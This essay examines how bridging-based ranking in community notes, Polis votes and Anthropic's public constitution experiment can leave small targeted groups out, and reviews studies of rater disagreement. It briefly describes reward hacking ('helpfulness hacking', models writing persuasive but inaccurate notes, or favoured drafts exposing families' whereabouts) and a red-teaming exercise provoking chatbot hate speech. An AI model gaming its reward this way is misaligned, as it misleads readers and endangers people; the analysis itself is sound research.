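Under the Guiding Principles, companies should weigh harms and also learn about them from the people who may be harmed. Hattotuwa quotes Principle 18, which calls for "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups and other relevant stakeholders". Under Principle 20, a company should then monitor whether its response works, which the Oversight Board reads as requiring input from the people affected.

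Consultation differs from rating in who takes part and what they can say. Meta's contributors are volunteers who meet its conditions and get a place from the waiting list. A consultation on the measles post would begin with the families the post put at risk, even if none of them used Facebook. They could describe the threats and lost work, and could ask Meta to remove the post instead of adding a note. On the rating form, they could only judge a particular note.

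A consultation can also give severity more weight than the score does. One well-supported account of an assault could be reason enough to change a policy. Consultation can take place before a launch, so people can object before a harmful note appears.

But consultation gives affected people no control over the decision. A rating enters the calculation automatically, whereas a company can listen to an objection and ignore it, or not ask at all. Hattotuwa recalls that the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, an American civil rights organisation, left Meta's civil rights advisory committee after the company changed its content rules without consulting it.

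Before launching community notes in the United States, Meta reviewed research on whether such notes are accurate and trusted by the public. It did not tell the Board that any of this research concerned human rights harms. The Board received 23 public comments and held two roundtables with about 30 participants. Eight comments came from the United States and Canada and none from sub-Saharan Africa, though the roundtables included participants from Africa. The Board describes the participants as researchers, fact-checkers, technical experts and advocates, so it is unclear how many belonged to the minorities its argument concerns.

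Meta has promised to test the system in each new market before launching it. During those tests, Meta could show proposed notes to people from local minorities, ask which ones would harm them, and check whether the algorithm would publish those notes.

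## Language models trained on bridged judgments

In the systems described so far, people rate a text and the score decides whether anyone else sees it. A developer can also use such ratings to train a language model. The ratings then influence many outputs that nobody rates, and gaps in the rater pool can carry over into those outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried this with votes on general principles. X trains a model on ratings of individual notes to write notes that people will rate as helpful.

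### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles called the constitution. For each training prompt, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. These choices train a preference model, which scores responses during further training.

Anthropic's employees wrote the company's original constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to produce another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

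A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match them by race because its tools did not track it. To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In a pilot without this screen, participants had submitted confused or meaningless statements. The researchers assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. This is weak support, since the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT.

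Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, starting with 21 that the researchers supplied. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per person by the researchers' count. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. The average participant therefore voted on about one in eight of the remaining statements.

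Polis found two opinion clusters, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. Group-aware consensus, the product of the two clusters' approval rates, ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

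*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". But the cut-off is much stricter than a majority. A statement that both clusters approve of at the same rate needs at least 85 per cent approval in each. The ban in the library example had 72 per cent approval in each cluster, so it would have failed. A moderator would probably have removed it as hateful anyway.

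But the objection holds for small groups. People who make up less than 15 per cent of each cluster cannot block a principle that everyone else supports. A group that is one per cent of the population would have about ten members in the sample, and only one or two would vote on any given statement.

### Why bias fell

Huang and colleagues trained two models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the prompts, human feedback data and random seeds. They then tested both on BBQ, a benchmark that measures social stereotypes by asking questions without enough information to answer them. A passage might mention two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and ask which was less capable. A model that names the wheelchair user is relying on a stereotype.

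The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased than the other on all nine social dimensions tested. It was also less biased than Claude Instant 1.2, a released Anthropic model of the same size, on six of the nine. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the 2023 blog post announcing the results, reports especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance but calls the overall difference "clear but small". The two models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3 and 72.4 per cent on a test of language understanding and 85.6 and 85.2 per cent on school mathematics.

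Raters' concern for other people may explain part of this. One of the public's principles favours responses that are understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. To reach the cut-off of 0.723, a statement needed at least 72 per cent approval in each cluster, so many people without disabilities must have voted for this one. The resulting model may then treat disabled people better, including those who did not take part in the vote.

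The public model may also have shown less bias because its constitution puts much more weight on objectivity than Anthropic's does and tells the model not to give information without high confidence. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model trained to avoid unsupported claims would give that answer more often even if no voter had thought about disabled people. Bias about physical appearance fell sharply even though none of the 75 principles mentions appearance. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution was more biased, although that constitution explicitly discourages stereotypes.

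Retraining the model without the disability principle could have tested whether that principle reduced disability bias. With only one model per constitution, some of the difference between the models may be due to chance, and the nine results are not independent because they all come from the same two models. Training several models on each constitution with different seeds would have helped show how much of the difference was chance.

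A comparison by human judges did not show the same advantage. American crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the responses they preferred, and the researchers used these choices to calculate Elo scores, as in chess. For harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 and the one trained on the public's scored 0, each with an uncertainty of about 9 points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while the blog post reports no significant difference. The evidence that the public's constitution protected anyone better therefore comes from BBQ.

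### Who was absent from the vote

Nobody outside the United States voted, and the resulting constitution reflects this. Under four of the principles in Anthropic's constitution, the model should avoid responses that might seem harmful or offensive to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The public's constitution has no equivalent. The initial statements that the researchers put to participants included "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" and another that would have had the AI prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Neither has a counterpart among the public constitution's 75 principles, presumably because both fell below the cut-off.

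The participants approved of general protections for other people, such as treating everyone equally, accepting people of different races and religions, and avoiding harm to "the user or anyone else". They agreed less on giving particular groups special attention. On this point, a small group of employees wrote more explicit protections for people abroad than a bridged vote of Americans produced. It is unknown whether that made any difference to people abroad, because BBQ was designed around stereotypes in the United States.

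The people a chatbot describes had no separate role in the process either. Some of them were surely among the 1,002, but they voted as members of the public, and nobody asked what a chatbot had written about them. Anthropic considered recruiting through organisations such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning before choosing a representative sample. A representative sample is easier to defend as fair, but a small group that bears much of the harm gets votes only in proportion to its size.

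Huang and colleagues also chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, to protect participants' privacy and avoid claiming to speak for any group. They acknowledged that such an analysis might help ensure that marginalised people were adequately represented. The study therefore doesn't show whether people with disabilities supported the principle about disability.

Anthropic has since surveyed 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns and 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and it has held dozens of focus groups. The survey of users reaches far beyond the United States, but it leaves out people who have never used Claude and can still be harmed by what it writes about them. Asking people about their concerns also differs from letting them vote on principles that Anthropic will use in training.

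### Predicted ratings as a reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a more direct use of bridging. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. Under their proposal, both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. The ratings also train the models, a process they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work in three steps:

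1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of users would rate a draft.
2. The software combines these predictions into the note intercept that the draft would be expected to receive.
3. The writing model receives that intercept as its reward, so training makes drafts with high expected intercepts more likely.

If $\hat r_k(y)$ is the predicted rating of draft $y$ by users of type $k$, the reward is

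$$R(y) = \hat i\big(\hat r_1(y), \hat r_2(y), \dots, \hat r_K(y)\big)$$

where $\hat i$ is the intercept computed from the $K$ predictions. Two drafts with the same predicted ratings get the same reward, even if one of them would get somebody hurt.

Suppose the model is writing a note on the measles post. Draft A cites the health department's finding that the outbreak began elsewhere. Draft B adds the name of the building where most of the immigrant families live, which makes the note look better researched. Every type of user is predicted to rate A 0.90. Members of the community would rate B 0, and everyone else would rate it 0.92.

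If the community's members are spread evenly along the axis and everyone is equally lenient, the reward roughly follows the average predicted rating. With the community making up a share $s$ of the users represented in the prediction, draft B gets the higher reward whenever

$$0.92\,(1-s) > 0.90, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s < 0.022$$

If the community makes up less than about 2 per cent of these users, training favours the draft that reveals to hostile readers where the families live.

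A difference of 0.02 would hardly matter in ordinary Community Notes, because both drafts would clear the threshold. It matters more in training, which compares many thousands of drafts and reinforces whatever reliably scores a little higher. A human writer might leave out the building's name because she worries about the families. A language model might leave it out because of its earlier training, but this reward gives it no incentive to.

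The reward model can still partly protect people who never rate. If raters have marked down other notes that revealed where people live, it may predict low ratings for draft B. That would protect the families even though none had rated anything. But the reward model can learn this only if raters noticed the danger in earlier notes and let it affect their ratings.

Li and colleagues warn of a related problem, "helpfulness hacking", in which models learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. They also worry that models will settle on a bland style that offends nobody, and suggest rewarding novelty as well as predicted approval. Better fact-checking would address the first worry, but it wouldn't stop draft B, which is accurate.

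### X's AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Columbia Journalism Review later reported that eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes that became visible each day. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a single system built by X's team, the Community Writer, was writing 52 per cent of them. It wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes, and its notes received only 22 per cent of ratings. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day rose by 86 per cent.

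People still decide which notes appear, but their past ratings now influence most of what happens before they see a draft. One of the two drafting models is a version of X's Grok that the team trained on Community Notes data, using what people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe this training only briefly, so it's unclear how closely it follows the proposal by Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Community Writer.

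Other models predict approval at different stages. One predicts whether a post will receive a helpful note, and the system usually writes nothing if the prediction is low. In June 2026, this model passed 17.1 per cent of the posts in the largest feed. Before this step, the feed included 73.4 per cent of the posts that received a helpful note from a human. Afterwards, it included 55.8 per cent. Another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. A third deletes submitted notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

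Having a model select posts saves volunteers a lot of time, but it may also rule out new attempts where raters failed to agree before. X rarely publishes notes on the most divisive subjects, and none of the 70 Marathi notes counted in 2025 had reached a verdict. Because the model receives each post's text and language, it could learn from such results to skip similar posts. Human raters would then have no chance to approve a protective correction. Indicator, a publication that has tracked the AI accounts, reported in 2026 that the languages and topics those accounts cover reflect the bias of their setup.

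Requests from users offer a way around this, but past results affect them too, because X gives requesters a helpfulness score based on the outcomes of their earlier requests. If the families keep requesting notes on hostile posts and raters keep failing to agree, their later requests will presumably count for less.

On the other hand, the families may get more notes. Humans proposed no notes on 42 per cent of the posts that had a helpful note in June 2026. The Community Writer is also fast, and when it and another writer both proposed notes that stayed up, it was first on 60 per cent of posts. Corrections during the 2024 British riots took many hours to appear, so a quick draft could prevent harm that a better but later one would not.

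Before an AI account may submit notes for rating, at least 49 of its 50 latest test notes must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. This safeguard is separate from the bridging score, but X trained the classifier on human-written notes and raters' tags. If raters seldom recognise an insult to a particular group as abuse, the classifier may not detect it either.

### What raters thought of AI-written notes

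Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. One model gathered evidence, another wrote the note from instructions, and a filter supplied by X checked the draft. They did not train the AI writer on ratings.

On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13.07 per cent, compared with 18.02 per cent of human notes), but they usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

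Raters can also attach tags that explain their judgments, and they were less likely to tag AI notes than human notes as argumentative or biased. The tag closest to harm covers spam, harassment or abuse. On posts with both kinds of note, raters who found fault with a note used this tag about equally often, for 5.0 per cent of AI notes and 5.5 per cent of human ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the tags reflect what raters noticed, and the people a post was about may have noticed something else.

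The AI notes did worse than human notes on one tag, "note not needed", which raters chose in 36.6 per cent of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7 per cent of those of human notes. Li and Bakker found that the AI writer often took jokes, satire or personal opinions too literally. The same weakness could make it miss an insult that depends on local knowledge, such as the "Italian-mafia" jibe in the Hindi draft.

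In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, for which Grok writes a draft and contributors rate it and suggest changes. A free-text box lets an affected person explain whom a draft would hurt and why, which she can't do with a rating. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 19,146 versions of Collaborative Notes on 10,600 posts.

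However, her explanation might not change the note. Grok at least partly adopted 37.7 per cent of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a value judgment. Many of these may have deserved to be ignored, since De and colleagues counted personal opinions as value judgments. But "this note humiliates people who did nothing wrong" might well count as one too. A member of the immigrant community would probably have a better chance of changing the note by pointing out a factual mistake than by describing the harm it would cause.

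Only a contributor with a strong record of writing helpful notes can start a collaborative note, and the software rejects drafts that aren't in English. The people who rate these notes are more polarised than other raters and far more active, averaging 936 ratings each compared with 252. Of the collaborative notes, 1.8 per cent reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone. Much of the difference is explained by how few people rated the collaborative notes, half of which had five raters or fewer.

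None of these three studies of AI-written notes recorded whether a rater belonged to the group that a post was about. Miller and colleagues, like Li and Bakker, group raters by the viewpoint that X's software infers. De and colleagues also consider the raters' experience and activity.

### Approving a principle and rating an output

Anthropic's participants and X's raters answered different kinds of questions. A participant could approve a principle about avoiding harm to "the user or anyone else" without knowing who might be harmed. During training, the grader model applies that principle to a particular response and can account for anyone who appears in it.

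Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a flyer warning neighbours about the families blamed for the measles outbreak. Although nobody voted on this flyer, the grader can prefer a response that refuses to identify the families because naming them would put them in danger. The danger then affects training without changing anyone's vote.

A rating reflects the danger in a note only if the rater notices it. A volunteer in another state may check that the building's name in draft B is correct and never think about who will turn up there. If most raters do the same, their ratings won't reflect the danger, and neither will a reward calculated from predictions of those ratings.

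Relying on general principles means that the grader, rather than the rater, has to detect the harm, and the grader may have blind spots too. It also has to decide what to do when principles conflict. Under the public's constitution, the model should be as helpful to the user as possible, which favours writing the flyer, and should avoid harming anyone else, which favours refusing. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

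A principle also affects training only if the prompts make it relevant. Anthropic used the same prompts for both constitutions and later called this "likely a mistake", because the prompts may have had little to do with some of the public's principles. The researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle.

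Voters can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. A resident might approve of accepting people of all races and religions and still vote to keep the immigrant families out of the library. Rating a particular output exposes that disagreement and gives an affected person who takes part something specific to object to.

Raters could notice harm more easily if two AI systems debated a note before people rated it, as Li and colleagues suggest. One system, the critic, would look for errors and misused sources, and the other would defend the note. X could also ask the critic to identify anyone the note might hurt and explain how. Raters who shared a prejudice against the families could ignore the warning, but the volunteer who had not thought about the building's name would have a reason to mark draft B down. A reward model trained on her rating could learn to penalise similar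 drafts.

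## Experiments that ask the targeted group to rate

How much a bridging system loses when a community's members are absent depends on whether outsiders usually notice the same harm in a text as members would. Where outsiders judge the text differently, their mistakes affect the score. Several experiments have measured this difference by having members of a targeted group and outsiders rate the same kind of material. None tested a bridging system. Their raters judged whether comments, posts or chatbot replies were toxic, offensive or hateful, whereas Community Notes contributors judge whether a note is helpful.

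### Three pools of raters, one set of comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. They chose 25,500 comments from a defunct news-commenting platform, of which a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which gave 382,500 ratings. The main question was whether a comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make people leave a discussion.

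On average the pools hardly differed. Control raters had 4 per cent lower odds than LGBTQ raters of calling a comment toxic, and the difference between control and African American raters was not statistically significant. The gap was wider for threats, where control raters' odds were 18 per cent lower than LGBTQ raters' and 29 per cent lower than African American raters'. Control raters were slightly more likely than African American raters to call a comment an insult.

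The pools differed widely on some individual comments, which these averages don't show. For about 12 per cent of comments, each specialised pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in each direction about equally often, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall averages. One comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ raters marked it as toxic, and none of the control raters did. But four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did.

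Goyal and colleagues recommend specialised pools for comments about identity, because 71 per cent of the comments on which the pools differed by a point or more mentioned an identity, compared with about 49 per cent of those on which they agreed exactly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the researchers had chosen two thirds of all the comments for mentioning one. If two thirds is the true share, the pools differed by a point or more on about 13 per cent of the comments that mentioned identity and 11 per cent of the rest. With five raters per pool, two panels of similar people would also differ that much on some comments by chance, and a second control pool would have shown on how many.

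### Matching raters to the group under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In January 2024, 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. For some conversations, they were told to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race, gender or combination of the two. Raters from the targeted group normally judged these conversations, but the project also collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison.

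Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, while outsiders judged that it had in 41 per cent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 17 per cent of the conversations were rated by both groups, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations.

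The raters' written reasons help explain the gap. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's hateful statement. So outsiders seem to miss hostility that is recognizable only to someone who knows how people usually talk about the group. A note could easily contain this kind of hostility, because contributors have reason to keep its language polite.

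STAR also had a way of handling disagreement that bridging systems lack. Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If the scores were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations, then gave and explained a further score. These arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. The evidence that this improved the ratings is qualitative, but it may have helped because a member who recognises an allusion can explain it to someone who does not, whereas a bridging system would use only her rating. The arbitrators also came from the targeted group, so this method needs more of its members than scoring without arbitration would.

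### What newer experiments change

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), the main recent test, finds a larger gap but doesn't support the simple view that outsiders overlook harm. In the study, 828 Americans rated 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ and Mexican people, Muslims, and women. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. The posts were machine-generated, and many were placed in an invented conversation.

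Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5 per cent of the posts. When they disagreed, it was more often the outsiders who called the post toxic and the members who found it harmless, especially when it was about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ people or Black people. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed what members considered harmful. For Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, the two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced. Adding the conversation made outsiders miss harm more often for most groups, which suggests that posts may be easier to judge in isolation than in a real conversation.

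The direction of the gap also depends on the material. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) found that Black raters considered the same comments more offensive than raters of other races did. In *ModelCitizens*, raters from outside the group were stricter about posts about Black people. The two results are compatible because Pei and Jurgens studied comments in general, not only comments about the raters' own group. But nobody could correct a bridging score by assuming that absent members of the targeted group would always have rated more harshly.

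A small experiment from October 2026 casts doubt on whether recruiting members of the targeted group is enough. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people in the United States and Canada rated how harmful posts were, from a set of 30 about immigration, religion or gender. Each post was meant to pass for an ordinary opinion while carrying a hostile meaning for people who knew the background. Half the raters had relevant experience, such as having migrated, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other half.

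A different intervention did raise the ratings. Before rating, 60 of the participants read a short scenario and discussed their own connection to the topic with a language model, which then turned what they had said into a first-person account. They could reread this account while rating. Their average harm rating was 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for participants who skipped this stage. The difference was somewhat larger among people without the relevant experience, who often drew on another part of their lives, such as class or where they grew up.

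This limits the earlier findings more than it overturns them. With 52 people in each half, the study could have missed a real difference. Its categories were also broad: a Buddhist and a Muslim both counted as having relevant experience of religion, though a post about Muslims might affect them differently. The higher ratings may also partly reflect participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted. Still, the result suggests that a platform could make raters more alert to harm without choosing different raters, for instance by asking them to consider the people in a post before rating a note on it.

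### Disagreement within the group

Members also disagree among themselves, which complicates any comparison between members and outsiders. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that treating a community as one side of a comparison hides differences in how its members see these words. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, reflection made raters disagree more. For posts about gender, their average harm rating hardly changed, but the ratings spread out because some people raised theirs and others lowered them.

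Disagreement within a group matters most when panels are small. Suppose 60 per cent of a group's members find a post toxic, and a panel of three members picked at random decides by majority. The panel will call the post toxic 65 per cent of the time, and two such panels from the same group will contradict each other 46 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of members find the post toxic, the two panels will still disagree 19 per cent of the time. Some of the 27.5 per cent disagreement in *ModelCitizens* must therefore come from using only three members and three outsiders, although Suvarna and colleagues did find significant differences between the two groups' ratings overall.

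Recruiting more members would help, but this is hard to do in the smallest groups. STAR tried to spread its raters evenly across groups but could not find enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. The immigrant community in the library example has ten voters. If six of them object to a comment and four do not, a platform that collects ratings from only two or three of them could easily misjudge whether most of the community objects.

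### What the gap would do to a bridging score

To see how much these differences would affect a bridging score, we can put them into the library example, with 45 people on the left, 45 on the right and ten members of the targeted group. We assume that everyone who does not object to a comment approves of it. The first comment has the average gap for hate speech in STAR, so 59 per cent of outsiders and 50 per cent of members approve. The second is like the comment about homosexuality, which every outsider accepted and every member rejected. The Polis products, without smoothing, are as follows.

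| Where the ten members are | Average gap | Complete disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Split evenly between the two clusters | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| In a third cluster of their own | 0.17 | 0 |

With the average gap, the members' absence hardly matters if they would have been spread across the two clusters. They also change little if they have their own cluster, because a comment approved by 59 per cent of each of the three clusters scores only 0.21. With complete disagreement, the members decide the result if they have their own cluster. If they are spread out, the comment still scores 0.81 and probably ranks near the top. The small average differences that Goyal and colleagues found are therefore only partly reassuring, because a bridging system scores each comment separately.

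Errors in opposite directions have different effects, so they don't cancel out. The system may publish something that demeans the group if outsiders miss the harm, or hide something harmless or even supportive, like the comment from the person afraid for gay relatives, if they see harm that members do not. *ModelCitizens* suggests that the second error is more common for most of the groups it covered. That would make bridging less likely to spread attacks on these groups than its critics fear, and more likely to suppress ordinary discussion of them.

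Suppose members of the targeted group find 400 of 1,000 posts toxic, and outsiders disagree with them about 275 posts, close to the proportions in *ModelCitizens*. Suppose also, as an invented split, that outsiders miss the harm in 100 posts and see harm in 175 that members consider harmless. If the system publishes only what outsiders accept, it publishes 525 posts, of which members consider 100 toxic. Using outsiders' judgment protects the group by lowering the toxic share from 40 to 19 per cent, but it also hides 175 of the 600 posts that members consider harmless.

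All of this assumes that left and right make the same mistakes. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) gives some idea of how much the two sides might differ. In its flagging experiment, supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3 per cent of abusive comments aimed at their own side and 49.4 per cent of those aimed at the other. They reported abuse of their opponents almost as often as abuse of their own side, but the result may not carry over to a third group that both sides dislike.

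The experiments probably understate the gap in one respect. Their raters answered a direct question about toxicity or harm, and in *ModelCitizens* they had to consider the targeted group, whereas someone rating a note for helpfulness may never think about that group. But a note often contains evidence and a link, which may tell outsiders things that a bare comment does not. Goyal and colleagues published every individual rating, so researchers could run a more direct test by fitting the Community Notes model to the control pool's ratings, fitting it again to all three pools, and seeing which comments cross a publication threshold.

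### Predicting how another group would react

If members of the targeted group are absent, a platform could ask its existing raters to predict what members would think, which is called vicarious rating. The outsiders in *ModelCitizens* in effect did this when they judged whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group. Their judgments matched the members' on 72.5 per cent of posts. This is only modestly better than calling every post harmless, which would have been right roughly 60 per cent of the time because about 40 per cent of the posts were toxic.

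Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) studied such predictions between political groups in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They had Democrats, Republicans and Independents rate 2,310 YouTube comments on cable news videos. Each rater judged whether a comment was offensive and whether people with other political affiliations would find it offensive. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' reactions. Democrats and Independents predicted each other's reactions reasonably well but predicted poorly what would offend Republicans.

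They found that the groups' predictions about one another matched most closely when Democrats and Independents predicted what Republicans would find offensive, though these predictions were often wrong. A bridging system that collected such predictions would treat this agreement as a sign of quality, but two groups may agree about a third only because they share the same picture of it.

The groups in this study were political parties, not vulnerable minorities. Outsiders might know less about a small immigrant community than Democrats know about Republicans, or they might be less motivated to misjudge it. Either way, a platform can't ensure that raters predict honestly, and a rater who wants a demeaning note published can predict that its targets won't mind.

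### Predicted and simulated members

Software can instead predict how the targeted group would rate a comment. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) presents a system that does this with two models. The first identifies the group that a comment targets. The second predicts how individual raters from that group would score the comment for offensiveness, using their demographic details and their answers to a survey about their experiences online. The system can therefore estimate the group's view even when most of the people who rated the comment were outsiders.

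The system predicted the average rating of the targeted group's members with an error of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. The error rose to 0.80 for comments that members found at least somewhat offensive, where accuracy matters most. The first step, naming the targeted groups, was also unreliable, and if the system names the wrong group, it predicts the opinions of the wrong people. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58 per cent of the time and was at least partly right 81 per cent of the time.

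Their system learned from real ratings by members of many groups. A platform with few members to learn from might have to train on outsiders' ratings instead, and *ModelCitizens* gives some idea of how much accuracy this would lose. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same small language model on members' ratings and on outsiders' ratings, then tested how often each version matched members' verdicts. The first matched them 75.2 per cent of the time and the second 72.3 per cent, a difference of about 19 of the 669 test posts. On average, then, outsiders' ratings contain most of what such a model can learn about members' views, though the extra errors may still fall on posts that take inside knowledge to judge.

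Ten existing language models and moderation tools, which lacked this training, did worse, matching members' verdicts on 58.6 to 69.7 per cent of posts. These tools are now more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The test also did not ask them to answer as members of the group, which other researchers have tried. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) gives language models personas from inside or outside the group that a text targets. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) asks a model whether a rater's group would find a post more or less offensive than a broad pool of raters would, and warns it not to infer an opinion from an identity.

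Munir and colleagues cite research finding that personas reproduce only a small part of the variation among real raters, and that a person's earlier judgments predict her ratings far better than her demographics do. People who have never rated anything have no earlier judgments to use, so a simulation of an absent group must rely mostly on demographics.

Simulated ratings would still add information to a bridging score, because they depend on the content of a note and not just on what its raters thought. Ten simulated members of the immigrant community might reject a note that reveals the families' address even if every real rater approved. But the simulation can only estimate a note's likely effects. Its ratings would be the same whether or not anyone had threatened the families, unless somebody supplied that information, whereas a real member can report harm that has already happened. If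 the simulation had its own cluster on Polis, its mistakes would also act almost as a veto on behalf of people who had never been asked.

### The cost to the people who rate

Asking real members avoids these problems, but they have to read attacks on people like themselves and sometimes explain why the attacks hurt. Goyal and colleagues tried to limit this burden by capping comments that an automated tool scored as likely to be toxic at 30 per cent of their sample. They also gave raters a chatroom for support. STAR gave raters rest periods and ways to opt out, and paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush.

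Prompting raters to reflect may make the work harder. Several participants in the experiment by Munir and colleagues described discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers argue that anyone who uses their method widely should count this emotional labour as a burden on workers, though they did not measure it. Their participants were paid, whereas Community Notes contributors are volunteers.

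When the targeted group is smaller, each member has to rate more notes. Suppose 100 hostile posts about the immigrant community circulate in a month, and the platform wants five members to rate a proposed note for each post. If ten members take part, each has to rate notes on 50 posts. In a pool of a thousand outsiders, half could supply the same number of ratings by rating one note each.

Recruiting members also means asking people who they are, and Fleisig and colleagues point out that people from a persecuted group may not be able to answer safely. They found that a rater's race, use of social media, and view on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted ratings about as well as a full set of demographic details. A platform could therefore ask fewer questions, but asking about race is itself sensitive in many places.

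They recommend using predictions to decide when to consult members, not to replace them. A platform could do this by holding a note and asking members to rate it only when the targeted group's predicted view differs sharply from the bridging score. If the software flagged notes on ten of the 100 hostile posts, each of the ten members would rate five notes instead of 50. The members would never see harmful notes that the software missed, so the platform would also need to show them a few unflagged notes at random.

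## Guaranteeing affected people a say: representation rules and the all-affected principle

A platform that consults members of a targeted group only when its software predicts a disagreement still decides when they get a say. A representation rule would instead guarantee any large enough group some representation in the result. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) propose one for comment sections in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. They work at Meta but tested the rule only on old data.

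A platform that scores each comment separately can fill the top of the list with comments that please the same few people. In one example, twelve users form two camps of six, and the platform shows three of five comments, ranking each by the lower of its approval rates in the two camps. Two comments each win approval in only one camp, so they score zero. The same two users, one from each camp, approve of the other three comments, which score 1/6 each. The platform shows these three, and ten of the twelve users see nothing they approve of.

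### Justified representation

Revel and colleagues borrow their remedy, justified representation, from the theory of committee elections. Suppose that a platform shows a set $S$ of $k$ comments to $n$ users, and let $A_u$ be the set of comments that user $u$ approves of. The set $S$ satisfies justified representation if, for every group $G$ of users,

$$|G| \ge \frac{n}{k}\ \text{ and }\ \bigcap_{u\in G} A_u \neq \emptyset \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_u\cap S\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for some } u\in G$$

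The rule requires that whenever at least $n/k$ people all approve of the same comment, at least one of them approves of something on the list. The threshold is $n/k$ because a list with $k$ places for $n$ people has one place for every $n/k$ of them. To test a list, we can set aside everyone who approves of something on it. The list fails if $n/k$ or more of the remaining people approve of the same comment.

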